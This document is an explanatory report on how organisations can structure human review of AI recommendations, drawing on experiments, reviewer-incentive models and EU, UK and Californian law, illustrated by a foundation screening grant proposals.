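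Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Of the additions to the screen described here, showing sources has the most direct support from an experiment of reasonable size. Explanations that contradicted themselves also reduced reliance on wrong answers, so the foundation shouldn't have a second model tidy up the rationales before officers read them.

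Links also have weaknesses. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people rarely clicked on them, and several studies in which the linked source did not support the claim. Both explanations and sources also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. In a proposal, a link to page nine can be accurate and still mislead, because page fourteen may contain the rest of the maintenance plan. The software should therefore also look for passages that count against each claim. Even then, adding links does not ensure that a rationale reflects how the software reached its conclusion.

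All the questions in the experiment had factual answers. On a subjective criterion, links would help only with the facts behind the verdict.

### Stated uncertainty

The confidence figures and warnings that are easiest to add do little to help officers judge when to look harder. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who saw how confident the system was whenever it was unsure did no better than those who saw only the suggestion and explanation. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

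Telling reviewers specifically where an AI system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues also describe work by Cabrera and colleagues in which people given this information caught more of the system's errors in three different kinds of task. The foundation's notice might read, "In our last test, the panel disagreed with 12 of the 20 rejections that cited maintenance." (The figures are invented.) Such a notice is more informative than an untested "85% confident", but it requires a test with enough cases of each kind and goes out of date when the supplier changes the model. Officers may also check objections less carefully when the notice doesn't mention them.

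### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes dropping the recommendation. Miller imagines two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always says which answer is right and then defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller wants software to work like Prudence. The officer would pick "advance" and see the evidence on each side, then do the same for "reject". She would have no recommendation to follow and would choose which options to explore.

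Le and colleagues tested a version of this with 302 people, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The software calculated how strongly each feature of a house counted for or against each price level:

weight of evidence = log (chance of the feature if the option is right ÷ chance of the feature if it is wrong)

Suppose 10% of high-priced houses are as old as this one, compared with 40% of the others. The weight is then log(0.10 ÷ 0.40), or about −1.4, so the house's age counts against "high". A positive weight would count in favour, and zero would mean that age makes no difference.

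One group saw the system's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence about all three price levels, also without a prediction. The system was wrong about 6 of the 12 houses. For the groups that saw no prediction, over-reliance means they happened to make the same mistake as the system.

| Shown on the screen | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Discernment (d′) |
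|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.28 |
| Evidence only, prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.12 |
| Evidence on every option | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.61 |

Over-reliance inevitably falls somewhat when people can't see the prediction, but the rise in discernment, calculated here from the average rates, suggests that showing evidence on every option had a further benefit. It also took no extra time. Hiding the prediction while showing only the evidence behind it worked badly. Participants' comments suggest that they ignored this evidence because they couldn't tell which price it was about.

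Misleading evidence could still lead participants to the wrong answer. For one house, everything on the screen pointed to a medium price, and everyone whose answers the researchers examined chose it, but the house had sold for a high price. Le and colleagues call the task somewhat subjective, although every answer could be checked against a recorded sale price. The weights also came from a simple statistical model. A language model that lists points for and against a proposal provides no such weights, and its choice of points can still favour one side.

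Miller recommends his approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make rarely and have time to explore. Choosing 40 grants from a shortlist fits that description, but a first pass through 2,000 proposals does not.

### Hiding rationales for subjective criteria

The MIT Solve results suggest a more selective rule of showing rationales only for objective criteria. Those rationales give the officer facts to check, whereas rationales for subjective criteria increased rejections without improving decisions overall. Withholding the subjective rationales is easy, saves reading time and makes the officer find her own reason for each rejection.

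The rule would remove only part of the AI's influence. Of the 32 percentage points that the AI added to rejections on subjective criteria, 20 came from the recommendation alone. The two kinds of criterion are also hard to separate, even in MIT Solve's own list.

A more serious objection is that nobody can check or contest reasons they can't see. Officers would miss factual mistakes behind a subjective verdict, and applicants would have nothing specific to appeal against. Managers wouldn't notice if the system kept marking down small teams for the same doubtful reason.

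The foundation can meet much of this objection by recording the rationale and revealing it only after the officer's first verdict. She can then still check its facts, and the file contains her own reasons as well as the system's. The closest test of this is Buçinca and colleagues' judge-first condition, but it used a factual task and showed the recommendation and explanation together. People can still abandon a sound judgement after reading a late rationale, as the medical students did, so the foundation should open it only when the verdicts differ or an applicant appeals, and should require the officer to explain any change of mind.

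### One proposal through a combined procedure

The foundation could combine several of these changes. Suppose the system again recommends rejecting the proposal for well sensors as not good enough for a full reading. The software saves the recommendation, the rationale and the model version before the officer opens the file.

| Step | What the officer sees | What the software records |
|---|---|---|
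| Objective criteria | The proposal, with recommendations, rationales and page links | "Prototype confirmed, page four" |
| First verdict | The proposal only | "Advance", confidence 5 out of 7, her reason |
| Recommendation | "Reject", without reasons | "Advance", confidence 4 |
| Rationale | Reasons for and against, with page links | Which claims she confirmed |
| Final verdict | Everything so far | "Advance", confidence 5, her reason |

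Her reason for the first verdict is that the sensors are cheap and two villages have agreed to try them. The recommendation to reject makes her less sure, but she keeps her verdict. Because it differs from the recommendation, the software opens the rationale. She follows the link about batteries and confirms that the budget covers one set, although the sensors need three over the life of the project. The maintenance plan on page nine names a local mechanic and a monthly visit, so calling it "thin" is a matter of opinion. The claim that similar sensors are already on sale has no link, so she marks it as unsupported. She decides that two more sets of batteries are a small expense and advances the proposal, with a note to ask about them.

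If both verdicts had been to reject, the rationale would have stayed closed and the proposal would have gone no further, unless it fell into the random sample that the foundation advances to estimate its mistakes. When the verdicts differ and the officer keeps hers, as she did here, hers stands.

If she had switched to "reject", the software would have prompted her to explain why. If she named a fact she had missed, the software would record it and the rejection would stand. If she could only say that she now gave the maintenance plan more weight, a second officer would read the proposal without any AI output and decide. A switch from "reject" to "advance" needs no such safeguard, because a mistake there leads only to an unnecessary reading.

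The MIT Solve figures give a rough idea of the extra work. If the AI changed verdicts as often here as it did there, officers would switch to "reject" on about 225 of the 708 proposals that the system rejects on subjective criteria. At half an hour each, second readings would take at most 113 hours. Officers could avoid a second reading by naming any fact at all as their reason for switching, so someone would have to check a few of these entries.

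The before-and-after record follows a standard research design. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made a prediction about a person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, read an AI's prediction and explanation, and then repeated both steps. They also had to select the features the AI had highlighted, to confirm they had read the text. The foundation's version adds a step between the recommendation and the rationale, so the file shows which one an officer was responding to when she changed her verdict.

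No experiment has tested this sequence as a whole, and few have tested its parts on subjective decisions. MIT Solve's experiment compared recommendations with and without rationales on a real subjective criterion, but it did not test two-sided rationales or page links, or require screeners to judge first. The study of psychiatric risk is the closest test of forcing functions on professional judgement, and it found no benefit. The evidence for two-sided rationales comes from exam problems, and the evidence for page links comes from factual questions. The first verdict takes the most staff time and has the most mixed results, so before adopting the whole procedure, the foundation should test that step by requiring it of a random half of its officers.

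## Time, incentives and authority to overrule

The procedure for the well-sensor proposal works only if the officer has half an hour to read the proposal, a reason to make the effort, and the authority to keep her verdict when the system disagrees. A better interface can't provide any of these conditions. Some laws require employers to provide some of them, mostly for decisions about matters such as jobs and credit, and the organisation decides whether to provide the rest.

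### What the law requires of human reviewers

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Many of these are listed in Annex III, which includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The list would cover software that helps the clean-water foundation hire a field manager, but probably not software that screens grant proposals, because private grants to project teams aren't on it.

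Article 14 mainly binds providers, the companies that develop or sell a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must supply the system in a form that lets reviewers understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. When AI identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

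Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell people when a listed system helps to make decisions about them. Neither article mentions time, although "support" could reasonably include it.

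The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed both articles in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026) and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level (official text, EUR-Lex).

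Article 86 gives anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. This covers decisions that a human made on the basis of the AI's output. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so it applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* indicates. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define these. It is therefore unclear whether a rejected applicant can use the right before December 2027.

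Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. According to guidance from EU data protection authorities, a token check doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

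In 2023, the EU Court of Justice rejected the German credit agency SCHUFA's argument that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. By that standard, a plausible rationale would not be enough if it omitted what produced the score.

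The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Act permits more automated decisions than before but keeps the right to human intervention. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Businesses already using it must comply from January 2027.

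| Rules | Decisions covered | Competence | Information | Power to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Those made with high-risk systems | Required | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | Required |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant and solely automated | In guidance | All relevant data, in guidance | In guidance |
| UK data protection law | Significant, without meaningful human involvement | In guidance | All available data and other relevant factors, in guidance | In guidance |
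| California privacy rules | Significant, without human involvement as the rules define it | Must know how to interpret the output | The output and other relevant information | Must have authority |

None of these rules sets a minimum time per case. Unlike the AI Act, the last three let an organisation avoid most of their duties by putting a qualified reviewer in the process. This gives organisations a reason to claim that their reviewers have real influence, and courts sometimes have to check whether they do. In a ruling cited by *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud.

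### Whether reviewers have what they need

The studies above suggest that many reviewers lack at least one of these conditions. MIT Solve's screeners had two and a half minutes per proposal. One recruiter used AI-written questions about technologies she did not understand, so she had little basis for judging the answers. In Allegheny County, hotline workers could overrule most scores themselves but needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating a family flagged as high-risk. These examples come from experiments, interviews and one public agency, so they don't show how common the problem is.

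A reviewer can also meet every legal condition and still not make the effort to check the case. She may know how the system works, have the whole file open and be free to change the verdict, but if the system is nearly always right, reading the file will usually seem pointless.

### Why better AI makes vigilance more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. As Knowledge at Wharton summarises their argument, reviewers of a reliable system spend most of their effort confirming output that was already correct, so as the system improves, an employer has to pay them more to stay attentive.

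In a simplified case, a thorough check costs the officer effort worth $2 and always reveals a mistake. She receives a reward *R* only when she catches one, and the recommendation is wrong with probability *p*. Checking is worth her while when

*p* × *R* ≥ $2

The reward must be at least $20 when the error rate is 10%, and at least $200 when it is 1%. The foundation's total cost does not rise, because paying $20 on one case in ten and paying $200 on one case in a hundred both average $2 a case.

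The cost rises in the model because the employer pays for correct decisions, not caught mistakes. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of their own result. There, the employer sees only whether the final decision was right, so an officer who copies every recommendation earns the reward in 90% or 99% of cases. Checking raises this to 100%, so the extra income from checking is still *p* × *R* and the reward must still be $20 or $200. But the foundation now pays it for every correct decision, so the bill for 2,000 proposals rises from $40,000 to $400,000 when the AI's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%.

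Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises linearly with the number of correct decisions, the average payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate. More elaborate schemes, such as a large bonus for a perfect record, might cost less, but under any scheme based only on accuracy, the lower limit on payment still grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, this limit doubles for a risk-neutral reviewer, while the limit for linear pay rises tenfold.

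If the foundation paid officers only for catching mistakes, it would have to establish that each override was right, which on a subjective criterion means convening a panel. An officer could also collect every reward by overruling every recommendation without reading anything.

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for each planted mistake they catch. If 5% of cases contain one, a $40 bonus makes a $2 check worthwhile however accurate the system is. An officer who screened 400 proposals would meet 20 planted mistakes and could earn $800. Yin and colleagues' model leaves out blind overruling because it assumes reviewers never turn a right answer into a wrong one. To discourage this in a yes-or-no decision, the foundation would also have to reward right verdicts on an equal number of test cases with correct recommendations. Always following the system and always overruling it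 would then earn the same, and only checking would earn more, but the maximum cost would double to $4 a case.

Organisations can also offer smaller rewards for vigilance when a system's mistakes are predictable. Suppose a system is wrong in 1% of cases, and all its mistakes concern the 5% of proposals that include unfamiliar technology. It is then wrong on one in five of those proposals, so in the simplified case a reward of $10 would be enough, and officers could skip the check on all other proposals. Knowledge at Wharton reports that this is why organisations benefit from systems with predictable strengths and weaknesses.

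In a related paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) argue that better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the worker must earn more to be motivated. In these mathematical models, people care only about money and effort. A programme officer who took the job because she cares about clean water may read proposals carefully without a bonus. Still, Dell'Acqua's recruiters reportedly put in less effort with a better system.

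### When reviewers would rather not know

Rewards also affect which information a reviewer chooses to see. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied this with real loans of $10,000 from a private American lender. Chan recruited 2,512 people online, according to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*. Each considered two unemployed borrowers, one classed by an AI system as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could approve both loans or only one, according to the plan Chan registered beforehand, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025).

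Half of the participants were offered a fixed bonus and half a bonus that depended on repayment. Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*, gives the amounts as $0.50 and $1.00. Many participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's risk assessment, and some could also choose whether to see the assessment itself.

*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk assessment but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose pay depended on loan repayment were more likely than the others to seek the prediction but also more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew it might involve race and gender. In one version of the study that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely than the others to avoid the explanation.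 This gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender, and it shrank when the explanation was described as purely financial.

Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Participants who learned that the AI had marked down borrowers for being female or non-White were more likely to overrule it, even though its recommendation was the profitable one. Someone who wanted the bonus could avoid that conflict by skipping the explanation. The comparison with arbitrary details makes this interpretation more convincing than the idea that people wanted less to read. Still, most people who skipped the explanation would probably have done so under either kind of pay. The bonuses were also tiny, and the explanations either listed the weight of each factor or described the system in general terms. Professionals reading a paragraph about a real client might behave differently.

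If the foundation paid its officers for how many funded projects succeeded, they might likewise prefer not to learn that the system marks down informal English. A colleague whose pay doesn't depend on those results could check the rationales from many cases for such patterns.

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict over fairness and found a different reason why people neglect explanations. Participants judged a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had not worked for two years. They said how much they would pay to find out whether this gap was the cause. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants now had grounds to distrust the label if the gap was the cause. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It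 rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers explained this reasoning to them.

An officer who has met the mechanic responsible for the well sensors is in a similar position. She may feel that she doesn't need the system's reasons because she knows the project, but she is the person best able to see that the system is wrong when it objects that "the maintenance plan is thin". Officers could be trained to check whether the system's objection depends on anything they know that isn't in the file.

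### Caseloads and the freedom to disagree

To set a caseload limit, an organisation first estimates how long a proper reading takes. Three officers who can each read for 25 hours a week over eight weeks have 600 hours, enough to read 1,200 of the 2,000 proposals at half an hour each. The foundation can then hire readers, extend the round, ask for a short preliminary application or openly accept that some proposals will get less attention. Without a limit, the officers will skim to get through them all, and the records will still show 2,000 human reviews. None of the experiments described so far varied reviewers' caseloads, so the case for a limit rests on inference.

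Formal authority to overrule a tool means little if disagreeing is more trouble than agreeing, as it was for Allegheny's workers when the tool showed a flag. Many organisations could create the same imbalance by accident, for example by requiring a written reason for each override but only a click for each agreement. The foundation should require a reason for both or for neither, and managers should check agreements as often as overrides. Managers should also judge an officer on what she could have known at the time. Following every recommendation to reject is the safest choice for her career if a failed project can be traced to her but wrongly rejected ones can't, however many there are.

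The Commission's HR and banking staff wanted a policy on when to overrule the system. Such a policy could state that officers may overrule any subjective recommendation on their own judgement, that they must cite a page to overrule an objective one, and that overrides will not count against them in their appraisals. Articles 14 and 26 require that reviewers can overrule the system, but they don't protect reviewers from managers who dislike overrides.

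### Second readers and appeals

A second reader adds most if she sees neither the AI output nor the first officer's verdict. In the invented test of the foundation's reviewers, officers who saw the AI's rationales followed 56% of its wrong recommendations, and readers without AI made the same mistake on 25% of those proposals. Both readers would be wrong on 14% if their mistakes were independent (0.56 × 0.25), and on 25% if every proposal that misled the unaided reader also misled the first officer. The real figure is probably in between, because some proposals are hard for everyone. A second reader who sees the same rationale is likely to repeat the first officer's mistakes more often, and seeing the first officer's verdict as well gives her another reason to agree.

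The AI Act requires this kind of separate confirmation only for remote biometric identification. For other uses, an organisation has to decide how many second readings it has the resources for and what to do when readers disagree. A third reader can settle the disagreement, or the foundation can advance any proposal that either reader supports.

Appeals bring in information that no internal reader has. The well-sensor team knows its mechanic lives in the next village, and will say so if the rejection letter mentions maintenance. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumers' organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that an explanation should enable people to recognise a violation of their rights and challenge it. A general description of how the system works won't do this. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*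 gives the example of a credit model in which income has half the weight overall, but credit history may have decided a particular case.

The letter should therefore state the reasons the officer relied on and disclose the AI's part in the decision, instead of repeating the system's rationale as though it were hers. Whoever hears the appeal should read the proposal and the applicant's reply before reading either verdict.

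Appeals can't show how often the foundation is wrong. If 40 of 1,000 rejected teams appeal and 12 succeed, the share of rejections that were wrong could be anything from about 1% upwards, because nobody has reconsidered the other 960. Confident applicants with spare time are probably more likely to appeal, and nobody appeals against a wrong decision in their own favour.

### Records and the two meanings of a low override rate

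TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* recommends that an employer be able to reconstruct what a candidate said, what the AI highlighted, what the recruiter reviewed and where human judgement entered. It also advises recording whether a score was used as one input among several, as a cut-off or as a ranking, because how the score was used can matter more than the score. The foundation would have most of this record if it kept everything its software saved at each step for the well-sensor proposal.

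The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is not enough for this. It covers only the logs that the system generates automatically, which may not include the officer's first verdict or her reasons. A foundation with one funding round a year that kept logs for only six months would also delete one round's logs before it could compare them with the next. It would need to keep them longer, although data protection law limits how long it can keep personal details.

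Managers will be tempted to reduce these records to an override rate, the share of recommendations that officers reject. This can be written as

override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the system's error rate, *h* is the share of wrong recommendations that officers overrule, and *f* is the share of right ones that they overrule. Suppose the rate is 3%. The system may be wrong in 3% of cases and the officers may catch every mistake. Or it may be wrong in 25% of cases, while officers overrule 6% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the right ones:

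(0.25 × 0.06) + (0.75 × 0.02) = 0.03

The first foundation has an excellent process, while the second wrongly accepts nearly a quarter of all recommendations. A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the supplier may have improved the software or the officers may have stopped reading. A high rate doesn't prove that officers are vigilant either, and setting a target would make matters worse, because officers could meet a 10% quota by overruling recommendations at random.

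To find out which reading is right, the foundation needs reference verdicts for a random sample of the recommendations that officers followed and another of those they overruled. Auditing only the overrides would miss the mistaken recommendations that officers accepted.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed tools

Some critics doubt that lawmakers should rely on human reviewers at all. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect of them. He thinks the rules do harm because they let governments adopt faulty or controversial tools on the assurance that a person will catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of the officials who bought the tool or the company that made it.

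Zanardelli (2025) observes in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* that decision-makers often assume human oversight is a "safe harbor". The economist Johannes Walter says in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy association IAPP, that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

Green would first require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. For the foundation, this would mean testing its officers before buying the software, and dropping the purchase if they could not catch the system's mistakes.

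Defenders of oversight rules can answer that Article 14 of the AI Act treats human oversight as an addition to a sound system, meant to reduce the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Under good conditions, reviewers can also make up for some of a tool's mistakes, as Allegheny's hotline workers did. A right to an explanation is of little use to the person who receives it unless someone has the power to change the outcome.

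This reply justifies keeping a reviewer who has information, time and authority, but not assuming that a reviewer has them. The AI Act is weak on that point. It requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not help much, since a warning about discrimination did not make the Commission's participants more cautious. Articles 14 and 26 don't explicitly require a deployer to measure whether its reviewers catch wrong recommendations. Adding such a test would answer much of Green's objection while keeping the reviewer. His demand for public approval would remain, because a panel's verdicts can't establish whether a government should score families or applicants at all.

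## Which decisions need stronger human review

Organisations don't have the staff to give every case a careful second reading, so they have to decide which cases get one. The clean-water foundation could choose between four levels of review. In a *sampled audit*, the AI's recommendation takes effect and staff check a random sample afterwards. Under *ordinary approval*, a reviewer sees the case and the AI output together, then approves or changes the recommendation. With *own verdict first*, the reviewer records a verdict before seeing the output. With *two independent reviewers*, two people decide separately and at least one never sees the output.

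### What should raise the level

A subjective criterion calls for stronger review because checking the facts in a rationale may not expose a wrong recommendation.

Decisions also need stronger human review when the AI often disagrees with people who haven't seen its output. One side must then often be wrong, and a persuasive rationale could change many decisions. In the MIT Solve experiment, unaided screeners agreed with only 24% of the AI's rejections on subjective criteria. Lane and colleagues suggest that a language model could filter out proposals that fail objective criteria before people see the rest, but in their own results, unaided screeners disagreed with about 41% of the AI's rejections on those criteria. The foundation should therefore measure disagreement on a sample of proposals before it treats any criterion as safe to automate.

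Decisions also need stronger review beforehand when mistakes are unlikely to be discovered later. If a system approves a duplicate invoice, someone may find the error in the accounts. Wrongly rejecting an applicant leaves no such trace, so the system's error rate could double without anyone at the foundation noticing.

Official schemes already single out decisions that could cause serious or irreversible harm. Canada's federal government sorts automated decisions into four levels of impact, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* takes account of how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed. In an older version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the effects at the lowest level were "reversible and brief" and those at the highest "irreversible and perpetual". The level determines which safeguards a department must provide. Under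 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must also update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. The foundation should do the same when its supplier replaces the model, since the new one may make different mistakes.

A reviewer who has information the AI lacks, perhaps from visiting a village or interviewing a candidate, can catch mistakes that rereading the file would not reveal. In Chan's loan experiment, explanations improved accuracy when they complemented what participants already knew. But people can give their own knowledge less weight after reading the AI's reasoning, as the role-playing hiring managers did, so reviewers should record their view before reading it.

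When officers have little time for each case, they can end up giving both approvals and independent verdicts with little thought. The foundation then has to give them more time or apply the higher level of review to fewer cases.

The framework *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) bases the level of oversight on a decision's consequences and the model's influence on it. That influence can be greater than the model's formal role. MIT Solve's screeners formally made every decision, but Okoone reports that they agreed with the AI 54% of the time when they couldn't see its recommendations and roughly 75% of the time when they could.

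### Eight decisions

The table applies the six features to eight common decisions. The scheme is based on the experiments, but nobody has tested whether organisations that follow it make better decisions.

| Decision | Level of review | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Sampled audit | None applies strongly: the applicant can point out the mistake and resubmit |
| Minimum qualification | Ordinary approval | Errors can stay invisible, though the facts are easy to check |
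| Judgement of potential | Own verdict first | The criterion is subjective |
| Shortlist | Own verdict first | Nobody meets the people left off it, so errors stay invisible |
| Final hire | Two independent reviewers | Interviewers hold information the AI lacks |
| Dismissal | Two independent reviewers | Harm is serious and hard to reverse |
| First sift of grant proposals | Own verdict first for subjective rejections, ordinary approval for the rest | Unaided reviewers often disagree with the AI |
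| Urgent-case queue | Own verdict first near the cut-off, sampled audit further down | Time per case is short |

These are minimum levels, and the law may require more for decisions about jobs. The details of a decision can also raise the level of review it needs. For example, deciding whether a nurse's foreign degree is equivalent to a local one takes judgement, unlike a quick check of a licence number, so an employer should treat that part of the qualification check as subjective.

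A completeness check would no longer be rated low if the deadline had passed and the applicant could not resubmit. A sampled audit can also miss mistakes. If staff check 100 cases and find none, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The level of human review for a final hire may be stricter than necessary. Okoone reports that the researchers who ran the MIT Solve experiment want separate tests of later stages, where evaluators have more information, fewer options and stronger reasons to check the AI's output. However, an employer makes far fewer final hires than it screens CVs, so a second reviewer for final hires adds little to the total cost.

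The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has people check the applications its AI rejects in a first sift. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot. The foundation trains its software on successful applications from earlier years. In the 2025 round, according to an article quoted in Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the software flagged 122 of 714 applications as unlikely to succeed. Two human reviewers checked these and reinstated 46 (38%). The other 592 applications went to specialists anyway, so wrongly passing one would only mean an unnecessary reading.

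Without the reviewers, the foundation would have rejected 46 proposals that its staff or advisers considered worth reading. The figures don't show whether the reviewers were right, or how many of the other 76 were worth reading. If the reviewers knew the software had flagged every proposal in front of them, they may have kept too few.

In the table, cases near the cut-off of an urgent-case queue get the most attention, because a change of rank matters most there. Reading every case twice would delay the most urgent ones. Reviewing a random sample of cases below the cut-off can show whether the ranking places serious cases too low. The Government of Canada says staff carry out similar random manual spot checks on a model that prioritises employment insurance cases.

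Even two careful reviewers can miss a fault that affects many cases slightly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that transcribes and evaluates applicants' answers, and may transcribe some applicants less accurately than others. A reviewer can disregard the software's evaluation of one applicant and judge that applicant herself, but someone has to look across many applicants to find the pattern. The paper's framework lets people in that role stop the evaluation software altogether.

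### When extra review pays

The foundation can also estimate whether a higher level is worth its cost. Extra review pays when

*e* × Δ*h* × cost of a missed mistake > cost of the review + (1 − *e*) × Δ*f* × cost of a wrong override

Here *e* is the system's error rate. Δ*h* is the increase in the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, and Δ*f* is the increase in the share of right recommendations that they overrule.

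Suppose, with invented figures, that the system is wrong in 15% of cases. Asking reviewers for their own verdict first raises the share of mistakes they catch by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%, and each mistake caught saves $2,000. The benefit per case, averaged over all cases, is

0.15 × 0.20 × $2,000 = $60

Reviewers also overrule 2 points more of the recommendations that were right, at a cost of $500 each:

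0.85 × 0.02 × $500 = $8.50

If the extra review costs $20 a case, the net gain is $60 − $8.50 − $20 = $31.50 a case, or $63,000 for 2,000 cases.

The next table shows how far each figure would have to change, with the others held constant, before the gain disappeared.

| Figure | In the example | No gain at |
|---|---|---|
| System's error rate | 15% | 7.3% |
| Extra mistakes caught | 20 points | 9.5 points |
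| Cost of a missed mistake | $2,000 | $950 |
| Extra wrong overrides | 2 points | 9.4 points |
| Cost of a wrong override | $500 | About $2,350 |
| Cost of the extra review | $20 | $51.50 |

Several of these figures may change together. If the supplier halves the error rate to 7.5%, reviewers may become less careful, as Dell'Acqua predicts. If the extra review then catches only 15 percentage points more of the mistakes, the benefit falls to $22.50 a case, the cost of wrong overrides rises to $9.25, and the foundation loses $6.75 a case.

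The average error rate can also hide cases where extra review costs more than it saves. Suppose 40% of cases are rejections on subjective criteria, and the system is wrong on 30% of those and 5% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 15%. With the original figures, extra review gains $93 on each subjective rejection and loses $9.50 on each of the other cases. Reviewing only the subjective rejections would raise the foundation's net gain from $31.50 to $37.20 per case, averaged across all cases.

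Few foundations can put a dollar figure on rejecting a good proposal, but they can work out how high that figure must be to justify extra review. In the example, the extra review is worthwhile if the foundation would pay at least $950 to avoid one such rejection. The foundation still needs to test its own reviewers to estimate the other figures. The calculation also leaves out who bears the loss. An employer may lose little by rejecting one of many good candidates, but the candidate may lose a year's income.

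### The case for less human review

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people can worsen results when they overrule a more accurate system. A broader argument is that human judgement is noisy as well as biased. Two officers may disagree about the same proposal, and one officer may judge it differently on a Friday evening than on a Monday morning, so an applicant's chances depend partly on luck. An organisation could instead use software to apply one standard to all 2,000 proposals. Auditors could test the software for bias with thousands of paired applications, and a correction would apply to every later case, neither of which is possible with 30 officers.

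There is a good deal of evidence that adding a person can lower accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare results from different tasks, the researchers used a standard measure called Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

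*g* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ typical spread of individual scores

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). This gap was slightly larger on tasks that required a choice between fixed options (*g* = −0.27).

Combinations of people and AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. The same researchers found that people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.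 Explanations and stated confidence made no significant difference to the combinations' performance.

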